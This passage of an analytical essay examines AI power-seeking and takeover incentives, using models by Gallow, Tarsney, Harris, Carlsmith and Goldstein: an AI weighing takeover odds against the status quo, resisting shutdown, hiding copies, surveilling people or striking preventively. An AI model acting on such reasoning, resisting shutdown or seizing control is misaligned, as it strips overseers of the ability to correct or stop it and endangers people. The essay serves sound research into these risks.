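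A defender could answer that an agent free in the world can also count sheep, on its own computers, so the world offers everything Dreamland does and more. This is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about which differences between states matter, and the theorem does not provide one.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that shuffled goals are poor evidence of an agent's actual goal. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he does not hold his values by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes would produce many more criminal shuffles without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, developers do not pick an AI's goals by shuffling. Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward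 function but may struggle to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. The argument from shuffling is therefore stronger if developers have only loose control over the goals an AI acquires in training.

### Gallow's objection

The philosopher Gallow also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology, since that would only delay the milk.

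Some people reply that a superintelligence could gain power with much less effort than a human could. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is assuming something about the AI's desires. He is right that intelligence alone does not determine what an agent wants to avoid. But if an AI's goal takes time and energy, the AI has a reason to care how much of them a takeover would use up, and a more capable AI could use less of both.

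Gallow then asks what a superintelligence would do if its desires were random. In his model, no possible history of the world is expected to satisfy the AI better than any other, and how much it likes one history is independent of how much it likes another. He proves that for any two options, random desires are just as likely to favour one as the other. But he also finds that the AI is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to make choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

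Gallow thinks the most plausible item on Bostrom's list is that an AI would try to keep its desires, but even this is disputed. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

The best reply to Gallow's equal-odds result came from a reader of *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of his paper. The reader pointed out that the result compares complete plans, while the convergence thesis is about how plans begin. In the grid, any two of the ten final states are equally likely to be the better one, so being off for good is as likely to beat sitting in the centre as the reverse. But the agent can reach nine of the ten only by avoiding shutdown at the start, so the best plan usually begins that way.

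The reader also proposed a test in which an agent has a million steps to make small changes to a world described by a thousand numbers. It can spend one step on technology that makes every later change ten times larger. The reader expected almost all random goals to favour the technology. Gallow replied that he did not know, because more plans would use the technology but their results might be harder to predict. The reader then suggested removing both effects by making the world fully predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same. It is then hard to see why most goals that take many steps would not favour the technology.

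Gallow accepts that an agent will tend to make choices that lead to more choices, but he warns against reading this as a wish to survive. Suppose an AI can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it lives. More of its possible plans begin with roulette, so an AI with random desires is more likely to choose roulette, even though it could die. He also warns that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

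Both warnings limit what anyone can conclude from the assumption that an AI's desires are random, which Gallow made only for the sake of argument. He grants that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary, and he calls for careful empirical work on what future AI systems will want, if they want anything.

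## Does having no rivals raise or lower the incentive to take control?

An AI that would find control useful might still not try to take it, because the attempt could fail and the AI may already be getting most of what it wants. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the likelihood of AI aggression depends on how an AI values cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression.

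We assign a successful takeover the value 1 and a failed one the value 0. *p* is the AI's estimate of its chance of success, and *v* is the value, on the same scale, of leaving things as they are. The expected value of an attempt is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so the AI tries to take control when *p* is greater than *v*. The four cases below use invented numbers.

| Situation | Chance of success, *p* | Value of leaving things as they are, *v* | Does the AI take control? |
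|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals present | 0.2 | 0.4 | No |
| Rivals gone | 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Rivals gone, wants easily met | 0.9 | 0.95 | No |
| Rivals about to strike | 0.2 | 0.1 | Yes |

An AI with rivals would probably lose a fight, and its prospects without a fight are only moderate because the rivals use resources it wants and may one day replace it. If the rivals disappear, its chance of successfully taking control (*p*) rises because hardly anyone can stop it, but the value of leaving things alone (*v*) rises too because it has more to enjoy. People who expect a lone AI to be peaceable tend to think about the rise in *v*, while people who expect a takeover tend to think about *p*. Losing its rivals gives the AI a stronger incentive to take control only if *p* rises by more than *v*. In the table, *p* rises by 0.7 and *v* by 0.3, which is enough to change the AI's decision. If the AI has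 modest wants, *v* may rise so far that it has no reason to take control.

When rivals are about to strike, *v* falls so low that trying to take control is worthwhile even at poor odds. This is the reason Sotala gives for an AI to strike early, and it doesn't apply to an AI without rivals.

A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that the usual argument for AI takeover proves too much, because people also live among others who don't fully share their values, yet they rarely try to take over the world by force. But nearly everyone who has ever lived has had rivals, a negligible chance of ruling the world and a life worth keeping. Human history is therefore good evidence that agents with different values can live side by side when none of them could take over, but much weaker evidence about how an agent would behave if it could.

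### When security is the only gain

In the shutdown model of *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, an AI gains nothing from taking control except safety from shutdown. It earns a reward *r* at every step until its overseers shut it down, which has probability *s* at each step. Taking control always succeeds, but it uses up one step and has a cost *C*. The discount rate γ again represents the AI's patience. The two choices are worth

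Taking control: γ*r* / (1 − γ) − *C*

Leaving things as they are: *r* / (1 − γ(1 − *s*))

Suppose γ is 0.99 and *s* is 0.01. Taking control is then worth 99*r* − *C*, while leaving its overseers alone is worth about 50*r*, so the AI will take control unless *C* is more than about 49 steps' reward. A less patient AI, with γ at 0.9, would leave its overseers alone even if *C* were zero, because it would get 9*r* from taking control and about 9.2*r* from leaving them alone.

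If nobody can shut the AI down, *s* is zero. Leaving things alone is then worth 100*r* to the patient AI, which is more than it could get by taking control. In this model, an AI that is already secure has no reason to confront anyone.

This result supports the hope that a lone AI would be peaceable, but it follows from a model in which people can do nothing except switch the AI off. Real people also use land and electricity, and they make decisions that an AI might want to overrule. An AI that nobody could switch off might still do better by taking control of those resources and decisions.

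### Absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a more general reason to think that a lone AI would be tempted to take control. Tarsney describes an agent's situation by the lotteries it can choose among through its actions. A lottery is a list of possible final outcomes with a probability for each. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, and absolute power when it can bring about any outcome it likes with certainty.

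An expected-utility maximiser gives each outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the lottery over outcomes with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Every such agent ranks absolute power at least as high as any other situation, because absolute power lets it choose its favourite outcome. If that outcome has a utility of 1, no lottery is worth more than 1, since a lottery's average utility can't be higher than that of its best outcome. Another situation is equally good only if the agent could already be sure of an outcome it likes as much.

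This argument works for any goal, but it doesn't extend to smaller amounts of power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With ten possible outcomes, for example, the agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leave the rest at 1/12 each.

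| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the other agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Neither choice gives more power in a sense both agents would care about.

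Tarsney thinks that choices in a complex plural world would often be hard to rank in this way. Even the most powerful people today can't hope for anything like absolute power. Seeking power is risky, and it rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. So even if we know that power helps with most goals, we may not be able to predict much about how an AI in such a world would behave. We can predict more about an AI with a good chance of gaining absolute power. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so the argument does not depend on perfect control.

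The argument concerns the value of having absolute power, which the AI would still have to obtain. Tarsney expects most expected-utility maximisers to be tempted to seek power unless their prospects are already very good or they would lose a great deal by trying. In terms of the choice rule, he has shown that success has the maximum value for every such agent, but *v* and the losses from trying still depend on the particular AI.

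Tarsney also leaves open whether one agent's power has to come at another's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any toppings another suggested. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody has lost any. He finds it plausible that power does come at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't prevent it. People don't usually defer to one another about land or laws, so an AI with absolute power over these would probably have taken some power from people.

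### One human and one dominant AI

Harris used the two-agent version of the POWER measure to study how one agent's power affects another's. The agents stand for a human and a far more capable AI. Both move around the three-by-three grid and can pass through each other or share a cell.

The simulated human learns first, while the AI moves at random. Harris then freezes the human's behaviour and trains the AI to do as well as possible against it, assuming that a powerful AI would learn much faster than people. After repeating this for many pairs of goals, Harris calculates each agent's POWER for all 81 combinations of positions.

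When both agents had the same goal, their POWER was identical everywhere. The human did slightly better in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with the AI in a corner (0.914). The AI was better at pursuing their shared goal, so the human gained more from the AI's freedom to move than from the human's own.

When the AI and the human had unrelated goals, the correlation between their POWER was about −0.5, on a scale from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) to 1 (the two rise and fall together exactly). Positions that were good for the AI therefore tended to be bad for the human, although neither had the goal of harming the other.

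Harris then gave the agents the same goal in some trials and unrelated goals in the rest. The correlation between the agents' POWER rose to zero when they shared a goal in about one trial out of five, which here means a correlation of about 0.2 between their goals. Mixing the goals in another way could give a different threshold, so the figure is not an estimate of how closely a real AI's goals would have to match ours.

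The agents can walk through each other, but they still come into conflict because Harris attached the rewards to pairs of positions. When the AI moves, the rewards that the human can reach change, so each agent has a stake in where the other goes. If each had cared only about its own cell, neither could have affected the other and the correlation would have been zero. The experiment therefore shows how conflict can arise between agents with unrelated goals who both care about the same things, but it doesn't show that any two agents with different goals must be in conflict.

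The human did worse when the AI had more options, but the AI's own POWER hardly depended on where the human stood, so it had almost nothing to gain by driving the human into a corner. An AI this far ahead could make people worse off as a side effect without finding it useful to restrict them.

That changed in a larger experiment, a maze of 31 cells in which Harris stopped the agents from sharing a cell. Short-sighted agents then conflicted less than before, because both did better by keeping out of each other's way, but far-sighted agents conflicted more. The far-sighted AI had its highest POWER when it was close enough to trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The value of this trap appeared fairly suddenly as Harris made the agents more patient. Here the AI gained from restricting the human even though it had no other AI to compete with.

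Harris describes these results as anecdotal examples from a few of several hundred experiments. They also assume that the human never changes its behaviour after the AI arrives and that the AI has full information about how the human will act. Both assumptions are strong, because people facing a takeover would try to respond and might hide their plans.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) criticise a similar assumption in AI research generally. They argue that developers train and test AI systems as if the rest of the world stood still, although people, institutions and other AIs adapt to what a system does. In one of their imagined examples, reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings and restaurants respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

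Trivedi and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AIs become more capable, because the more thoroughly an AI exploits people's habits, the more reason people have to change them. A lone AI that estimated its chance of success from people's past behavior could therefore be too confident and might attempt a takeover that fails. If it understood the problem, it would lower its estimate of *p* and have more reason not to try.

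### Agents that cannot reach each other

Turner describes a case in which an AI with bad goals is no danger to people. He imagines a universe divided into two halves, with a human in one and an AI in the other. Once the human has given the AI its goal, neither half can affect the other.

Suppose the AI's total utility is the sum of the utilities of the two halves of the universe. The AI can't affect the human's half, so that half adds the same amount whatever the AI does. An AI that considers only the effects its actions cause can therefore ignore the human. It may do terrible things with its own half, but it has no reason to kill the human or take power from them. Turner concludes that the danger from power-seeking depends on an AI's environment as well as its goals.

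The divided universe removes every shared resource and every way for people to interfere, as well as competition. A lone AI on Earth would still share land, sunlight and materials with billions of people, so having no rivals does not put it in the situation Turner describes.

People need only a tiny part of what an advanced AI could use. According to *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. The essay compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, which he could easily afford but wouldn't necessarily give. An AI that always wants more energy would likewise need a reason to leave the gap, since closing it would gain a little more. Very slight concern for people would be reason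 enough if sunlight were the only thing at stake.

An AI could also avoid harming people by protecting its off switch with Zador's force field. In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Zador compared the robot that kills people to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638. That answer is correct, but there are far more natural ones.

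This is a good reason to doubt that an all-powerful robot would kill just to protect its switch. But the choice rule is about whether an AI takes control, and putting up the shield is one way of taking control, which is why Russell objected to it. The shield may even make a takeover more likely, since a robot that would never kill anyone might see nothing wrong with putting one up. The shield also protects only the switch, so a robot that wanted land people were living on would need another harmless method, and there might not be one.

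### Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking

An AI has to be a certain kind of agent before the choice rule applies to it at all. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Carlsmith divides the conditions for dangerous power-seeking into three groups:

- **Agency:** the AI makes plans, acts on them and sticks to them, and a takeover is among the plans it considers.
- **Motivation:** it cares about the consequences of its actions, over a period long enough to gain power and use it.
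- **Incentive:** taking control looks better to it overall than its best alternative.

An AI that cares only about finishing some code in the next ten minutes may have no time to seize more computers and use them, even if nobody could stop it. Losing rivals mainly affects the incentive conditions. Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs that meet or nearly meet the agency and motivation conditions, because companies want AIs that can carry out long, complicated projects. He is much less sure about the incentive conditions.

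Carlsmith divides the incentive into four parts, using the example of an employee who thinks about hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but would have to spend the rest of her life on the run. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present job (satisfaction), wants the money (ambition), minds lying and stealing (inhibition), and fears getting caught (failure aversion). In the choice rule, satisfaction is *v*, and the other three help determine what an attempt is worth.

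If an AI can take over the world very easily and in many ways, two of these parts matter much less. It has little reason to fear failing, because it probably won't fail. Its inhibitions may not restrain it either, since it can look for a method they don't rule out. An AI that refuses to lie might find an honest way to take control, and one that refuses to kill could use Zador's shield. Carlsmith concludes that such an AI needs only enough ambition to prefer ruling the world to its best alternative.

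An AI that is certain of success (*p* = 1) and has no scruples will take control whenever *v* is even slightly below 1. An AI that could take over this easily would therefore leave people in charge only if it were almost completely satisfied or had an aversion that it couldn't get around.

### Wants that are easily met

A lone AI is more likely to be satisfied if its wants have limits. Suppose its utility rises in direct proportion to the resources it controls, and people let it have 1 per cent of everything within reach. Then *v* is 0.01, and the AI will attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 1 per cent. But if each additional resource is worth less to it than the last, a small share can be worth almost as much as the whole.

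Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a research paper, proposes training AIs to value resources in this way, so that developers can pay them to cooperate. The authors suggest the utility function

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*)

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and α determines how quickly its wants are met. If α is 0.01, the first $100 is worth 0.63 to the AI, $394 is worth 0.98, and unlimited wealth is worth 1. Suppose this AI thinks that a takeover has a 50 per cent chance of success and that people have a 51 per cent chance of paying it as promised. An offer of $394 is then worth 0.51 × 0.98, or just over 0.5, so the AI accepts. Spread over time at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, the offer comes to about 10 cents a day. With the same chance of success, an AI whose utility rose in proportion to its resources would demand more than half the universe.

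A lone AI would probably have better odds than this. If it had a 90 per cent chance of success and was 95 per cent confident of being paid, it would still accept about $295. But if its chance of success rose to 99 per cent, no payment would be enough, because even an infinite sum would be worth only 0.95 to it, less than the expected value of trying to take control. People could then keep the peace only by becoming more trustworthy.

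Forethought accepts that deals would fail with AIs powerful enough to be almost certain of taking control. It wants to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could help people make the later ones safe. These deals may therefore affect what kind of lone AI comes into existence, even if payments could not restrain that AI afterwards.

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a related proposal. It recommends giving AIs some of the unintended things they want, such as high scores on their tasks, if these take few resources to provide and developers have not caught the AI undermining their control. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but well-fed people have no need to. Suppose an AI is 99 per cent satisfied and is 96 per cent confident that developers will keep their promise. Its *v* is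 then 0.99 × 0.96, or about 0.95, as in the easily satisfied case at the start, so it will leave people in control if its chance of taking over is 0.9.

An AI whose modest wants are satisfied may still attempt a takeover if it also has an ambitious one. For example, an AI might get 0.9 of its possible utility from high scores and 0.1 from filling the galaxy with its own designs. If developers give it all the high scores it wants, *v* is 0.9. The AI will still attempt a takeover if its chance of success is 95 per cent, because the galaxy is then worth the risk of losing its scores, but not if its chance is 85 per cent. Redwood Research warns that satisfying an AI's modest wants can even make matters worse, by leaving it free to concentrate on an ambitious one.

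It is also hard to know whether training has limited an AI's wants. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* points out that developers can in practice train AIs only on low-stakes choices, but safety depends on what the AIs do when the stakes are astronomically high. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training AIs to avoid risk also increased their preference for immediate reward. It warns developers not to rely on such training for safety until they understand its side effects.

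### Aversion to taking control

An AI could also leave people in charge because it objects to taking control, even if it isn't satisfied. This aversion works like the penalty *c* in the coffee example, so the AI takes control only if *p* − *c* is greater than *v*. For the lone AI in the table, with *p* at 0.9 and *v* at 0.7, any aversion above 0.2 stops it.

What the AI objects to matters as much as how strongly it objects. A capable AI that objects to lying and killing may find a way to take control without doing either. An aversion to ruling people against their will could still restrain a lone AI that had got around all its other scruples, because no method of seizing control avoids doing that.

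An aversion to seeking power is hard to specify. Carlsmith notes that an AI running a company can't object to every kind of power-seeking, because a company has to win customers and raise money. It would have to object only to the kinds of power that people don't want it to have. An AI that got this distinction slightly wrong might refuse to compete for a contract, or be willing to take over a regulator.

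Tarsney suggests that the possibility of such an aversion may not much weaken the case for expecting AIs to seek power. If we know nothing about an AI's preferences, he argues, we should think it as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it. The two possibilities would roughly cancel out, and the AI might still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. But developers can try to train an aversion into an AI, and Tarsney does not claim that real AIs will have random preferences.

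In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner complains that participants in the 2019 debate missed the central question. He thinks they should have asked how likely it is that seeking power would be an AI's best choice, given what we believe about its goals and the world it will act in. For a lone AI with a very high chance of successfully taking control, the answer depends mostly on how satisfied it would be under human control and how strongly it would object to taking that control from humans.

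## Threats that remain when there is no rival

An AI that already has everything it wants could still take control to avoid losing it. In the choice rule, any danger to the AI lowers the value of leaving things as they are. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave a classic account of how fear of others leads to fighting. He named three main causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people attack for gain; distrust (he called it "diffidence"), which makes them attack for safety; and glory, which makes them attack over trifles such as a smile or a different opinion.

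An AI that doesn't care about rank has no reason to fight for glory, and without other powerful AIs it has fewer competitors, but distrust can remain. Hobbes thought that even someone "glad to be at ease within modest bounds" could not safely stay within them, because some neighbours enjoy conquest and grow stronger by it. He concluded that the most reasonable protection is to act first and master as many people as possible, "till he see no other power great enough to endanger him". A person can follow this reasoning without being greedy or cruel. As evidence of distrust, Hobbes pointed out that people lock their doors at night, and their chests against their own children and servants, even though armed officers enforce the law.

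On Hobbes's argument, distrust gives an AI a reason to conquer others only while someone can endanger it. Hobbes thought people could not count on staying that safe, because they are nearly equal, and the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. A lone AI is far stronger than any person, so distrust may give it less reason to fight. But people may still be able to switch it off or build another AI as strong, or its own parts may turn against each other.

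### People who can switch it off

A large AI system depends on power stations, chip factories and repair crews, so people have many ways to stop it besides switching it off. To make itself completely safe by force, the AI would have to either do without these facilities and workers or control them all, which would mean controlling much of the economy.

Milder means might be enough to keep the AI from being shut down. It could hide copies of itself in many countries so that no single government could shut it down, or make itself so useful that nobody wanted to. Being useful takes nothing away from people, but hidden copies would take away their ability to stop the AI, which is what Russell objected to in the force field example. People would still be free to run the rest of their affairs. But if they discovered the copies, they would probably see them as the start of a takeover and try to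 shut the AI down while they still could. The copies would then have put the AI in more danger, so it might do better to make a deal with people.

### Why a deal could fail

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), uses a standard theory of war to ask whether AIs and people could settle their conflicts peacefully. The theory treats war as a failure of bargaining. Suppose an AI and humanity both want a stock of resources worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a fraction *d* of the stock. The expected values of fighting are

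AI: *p*(1 − *d*)

People: (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

If war would destroy a share *d* of the stock, the two sides' expected payoffs from fighting add up to only 1 − *d*, so peace leaves them an extra *d* to share. For example, if each has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the stock, each can expect 0.4 of the original stock from fighting. Both would therefore prefer peace under any deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6.

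Rational parties should usually be able to find such a deal, but they sometimes fight anyway. The political scientist James Fearon described two reasons in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Each side may have private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it, or the parties may be unable to make promises that the other will believe.

Private information can leave the two sides with different estimates of *p*. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent and people put it at 30 per cent, each side expects 0.56 from war. No division of the stock gives both sides that much. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between AIs and people. The two sides have never fought a war, and nobody knows how to convert an AI's benchmark score into odds of winning one. Some people may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so put humanity's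 chance of winning at 100 per cent.

Goldstein recommends better measurement of what AIs can do. This would help if the only problem were a mistaken estimate, but *War as a Commitment Problem*, by the political scientist Robert Powell (2006), describes a case in which learning more brought war closer. In the 1930s the British government was unsure how much Hitler wanted. As it found out, it became more confident that it would rather fight him than meet his demands. People who measured an AI accurately might similarly discover that it was about to become more powerful than they were.

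### A promise the AI can't make

An AI that is gaining strength may be unable to make a believable promise, even if it is completely honest about how strong it is. Suppose people and an AI have resources worth 1 to divide this year and another 1 next year. The AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war now, but will have a 90 per cent chance next year. War destroys a fifth of the resources, and whoever wins this year keeps the remaining 1.6 from both years. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 to people and 0.16 to the AI.

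The AI proposes to take only 0.2 this year and 0.3 next year. People would get 1.5 in total and the AI 0.5, so both would do better than if they fought. But next year the AI could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a war, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.3.

| What happens | People get | The AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 1.44 | 0.16 |
| Both sides keep the bargain | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| The AI demands more next year | 1.08 at most | 0.92 at least |

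People can foresee this, so they do better to attack now. Even if the AI let them have everything this year, they would get at most 1.28 over the two years. The AI loses too, because it ends up with 0.16 when it would have accepted 0.5.

Slower growth would make a deal possible. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 30 per cent next year, people could count on at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 then. Taking everything this year would bring their total to at least 1.56, more than they could expect from war. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause several kinds of war in this way. Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how fast AIs become more capable and restricting their ability to improve themselves.

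In the example, people start the war with a preventive strike, like Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. An AI that expected such an attack might strike first or hide its growth. So people and a lone AI could end up in a war that neither wanted.

The off switch is especially hard to bargain over, because whoever gives way becomes weaker in every later negotiation. Goldstein compares it to the Golan Heights, the high ground between Israel and Syria, which would give a military advantage to whichever side held it. The AI has to trust people not to use a working switch unfairly, and if people give up the switch, they have to trust the AI with everything else. The AI's freedom to improve itself is hard to bargain over for the same reason.

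A war between AIs and people might also be hard to limit. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and some of its data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein proposes giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that any war could centre on its borders.

Goldstein confines his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. He compares much stronger ones to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger side loses almost nothing in a conflict. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 per cent of the resources, a deal would still be possible, but it would leave people with between 1 and 2 per cent of the resources. Distrust is likely to be most dangerous while the AI is overtaking people, because afterwards it has much less to fear from them. By then people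 also have much less to bargain with, so how the AI treats them depends mainly on what it wants.

### People who could build a second AI

An AI that people can't harm today might still face another AI that they build later. The first AI could use its lead to stop them from building it. Bostrom thought a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control might prevent internal challenges forever, although cryptography could make some kinds of singleton harder to establish.

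The AI might protect itself with less drastic measures. It could keep improving so that newcomers never became strong enough to threaten it. People could then build what they liked, but if they invested heavily, the AI would need a growing share of the world's resources to stay ahead. Alternatively, it could control only the supply of advanced chips. That would work for as long as making a dangerous AI required chips from a few very expensive factories. If people later learned to make one with ordinary computers, the AI would have to monitor those too.

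It would also have to watch them very closely. Suppose people make ten secret attempts a year to build a second AI, and the lone AI has a 99 per cent chance of catching each one. The chance that it misses at least one is about 10 per cent in the first year, but more than 99.99 per cent over a century. To keep the century's risk below 10 per cent, it would have to catch about 9,999 attempts in every 10,000. These figures exaggerate the danger, because an attempt that it missed might still fail, or produce an AI that it could easily defeat. But people don't forget how to build AI, so it would have to keep monitoring them indefinitely.

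An AI could keep up this surveillance without any hostile aim. It might never punish anyone who wasn't building an AI, and it might be protecting people from a much worse one. People would still be unable to end the surveillance, because the AI would be guarding against any agent strong enough to end it.

Having to guard against a threat forever can also be a reason to attack. Powell points out that a state may go to war because it expects permanent defence to cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose surveillance uses 1 unit of the AI's resources a year and γ, its patience, is 0.99. Guarding forever then uses a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 units. If the AI could permanently remove people's ability to build AIs using 60 units, it would save 40. With γ at 0.95, guarding would use only 20 units, so the AI would keep watching.

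How an AI would remove that ability depends on the AI. It might dismantle every chip factory, or it might kill everyone who could rebuild them. An AI that cared about people would weigh the harm to them, and might therefore prefer even perpetual surveillance.

### Its own copies, parts and successors

Parts of the AI might also come into conflict with each other. Wolf Tivy's essay *God Hates Singletons* (Palladium magazine, 2023) argues that no single agent could rule the world for long. A very large AI would need many copies and specialised parts, and in one of Tivy's examples its data centres on the east and west coasts of the United States end up in an armed dispute.

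Tivy thinks minds and states are only partly united, and only while they act against outside resistance. Without an enemy, the parts have less reason to cooperate and start competing for independence. Sharing ultimate values doesn't prevent this, because each part needs resources for its own work, as armies, intelligence agencies and industries do within one country. Disagreements about strategy can also divide an agent. If the AI can't work out from theory whether factories or self-replicating nanotechnology will work better, it may have to build both, and the two systems will then compete for space and materials. Tivy concludes that taking over the world is fatal, because he expects the factions to go to war and lose any values that don't help them survive.

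He also argues that an AI might be unable to prove that its copies and successors would stay loyal, because results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what a consistent formal system can prove about itself. According to Tivy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, spent about twenty years looking for designs with provably stable goals and then gave up.

One objection is that an AI could design itself to stay united. Tivy says it would need reliable cooperation with its copies, a way to preserve its values when it changes itself, early warning of revolts, and the ability to repair damage. He grants that an AI with these abilities would probably become a singleton. Members of a government have private thoughts and families of their own, and a ruler can't inspect their minds or replace them with earlier versions of themselves. An AI might be able to do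 both with its copies. It also wouldn't need proof that its copies were loyal if disloyalty were rare enough and it could correct failures in time.

Outside enemies don't always hold a state together, either. The Russian and Austro-Hungarian empires both broke apart under the strain of the First World War. Tivy's examples give us reason to take seriously the possibility that a very large AI could become internally divided, but they come from minds and states that nobody designed for unity, so they can't show that unity is impossible.

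An AI that worried about division could make fewer copies, give each a narrow job, or delay building a successor until it could check the successor's goals. These precautions restrict only the AI, but it would also have a reason to control people if it expected them to tamper with its copies or side with a rebellious faction. If Tivy were right that resistance keeps agents united, the AI might have a reason to keep an enemy. People could not rely on the AI's collapse to protect them, since a war among its factions could kill them too. Tivy himself expects human extinction if advanced AI works.

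### The United States after 1991

No AI has yet been without rivals, but the United States was in a partly similar position after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and left it without an equal. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), the political scientist William Wohlforth argued that a world with one great power would be durable and peaceful. He reasoned that no other state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so none would start one. The United States could also calm quarrels among other states, because whichever side it supported would almost certainly win.

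Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), agreed that great powers can't fight each other when there is only one, but pointed out that the United States had kept fighting weaker states. By his count, it was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. To compare periods, he counted the years each great power existed and how many of them it spent at war.

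| Period | Share of great-power years at war | Wars involving great powers, per 100 great-power years |
|---|---|---|
| Several great powers, 1816–1945 | 18% | 4.2 |
| Two great powers, 1946–1989 | 16% | 3.4 |
| One great power, 1990–2011 | 59% | 18.2 |

Monteiro attributes these wars largely to distrust. A weak state can't be sure that the only great power will stay restrained, and it has no other great power to protect it. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Iraqi foreign minister Tariq Aziz complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." Such a state may try to arm itself, preferably with nuclear weapons. The great power then has a reason to attack before the weapons are ready, even if it only wants to keep things as they are. One such war can also encourage other states to arm. Two weeks after Baghdad fell in 2003, North Korean officials told the Americans that their country had nuclear weapons.

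People living with a lone AI could be in a similar position to these weaker states. If they didn't trust it, they might secretly build a second AI for protection, and the lone AI might attack to stop them. This could happen even if both sides wanted only to be safe.

In a review of Monteiro's article, Wohlforth (2012) replied that the period after 1990 was the most peaceful since the modern system of states began in the seventeenth century, as measured by the number of wars, the number of people killed and several other indicators. He called Monteiro's statistics "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". Both wars soon became fights against insurgents, and those fights accounted for well over 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. Wohlforth also found it hard to connect Monteiro's theory to the actions of the Taliban, Al Qaeda and the Bush White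 House. He thought that having no equal allowed the United States to fight these wars but did not cause it to do so.

Wohlforth has better evidence about how violent the world was as a whole. Monteiro's count bears more directly on whether the strongest agent leaves weaker ones alone, and in this case it often didn't. But his last row covers a single country over 22 years, so two long wars are enough to produce most of the 59 per cent. That is too little evidence to establish that having no equal was the cause.

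The comparison with AI fails in other ways too. American governments had to answer to voters and reckon with the deaths of soldiers, and Wohlforth hoped that the experience of Iraq would make them more cautious. An AI might face neither voters nor casualties. But it might also lack the motives behind American policy, such as the wish to retaliate after the attacks of September 11. The political scientist Joshua Shifrinson argues that it is out of date to describe the United States as a power without equals.

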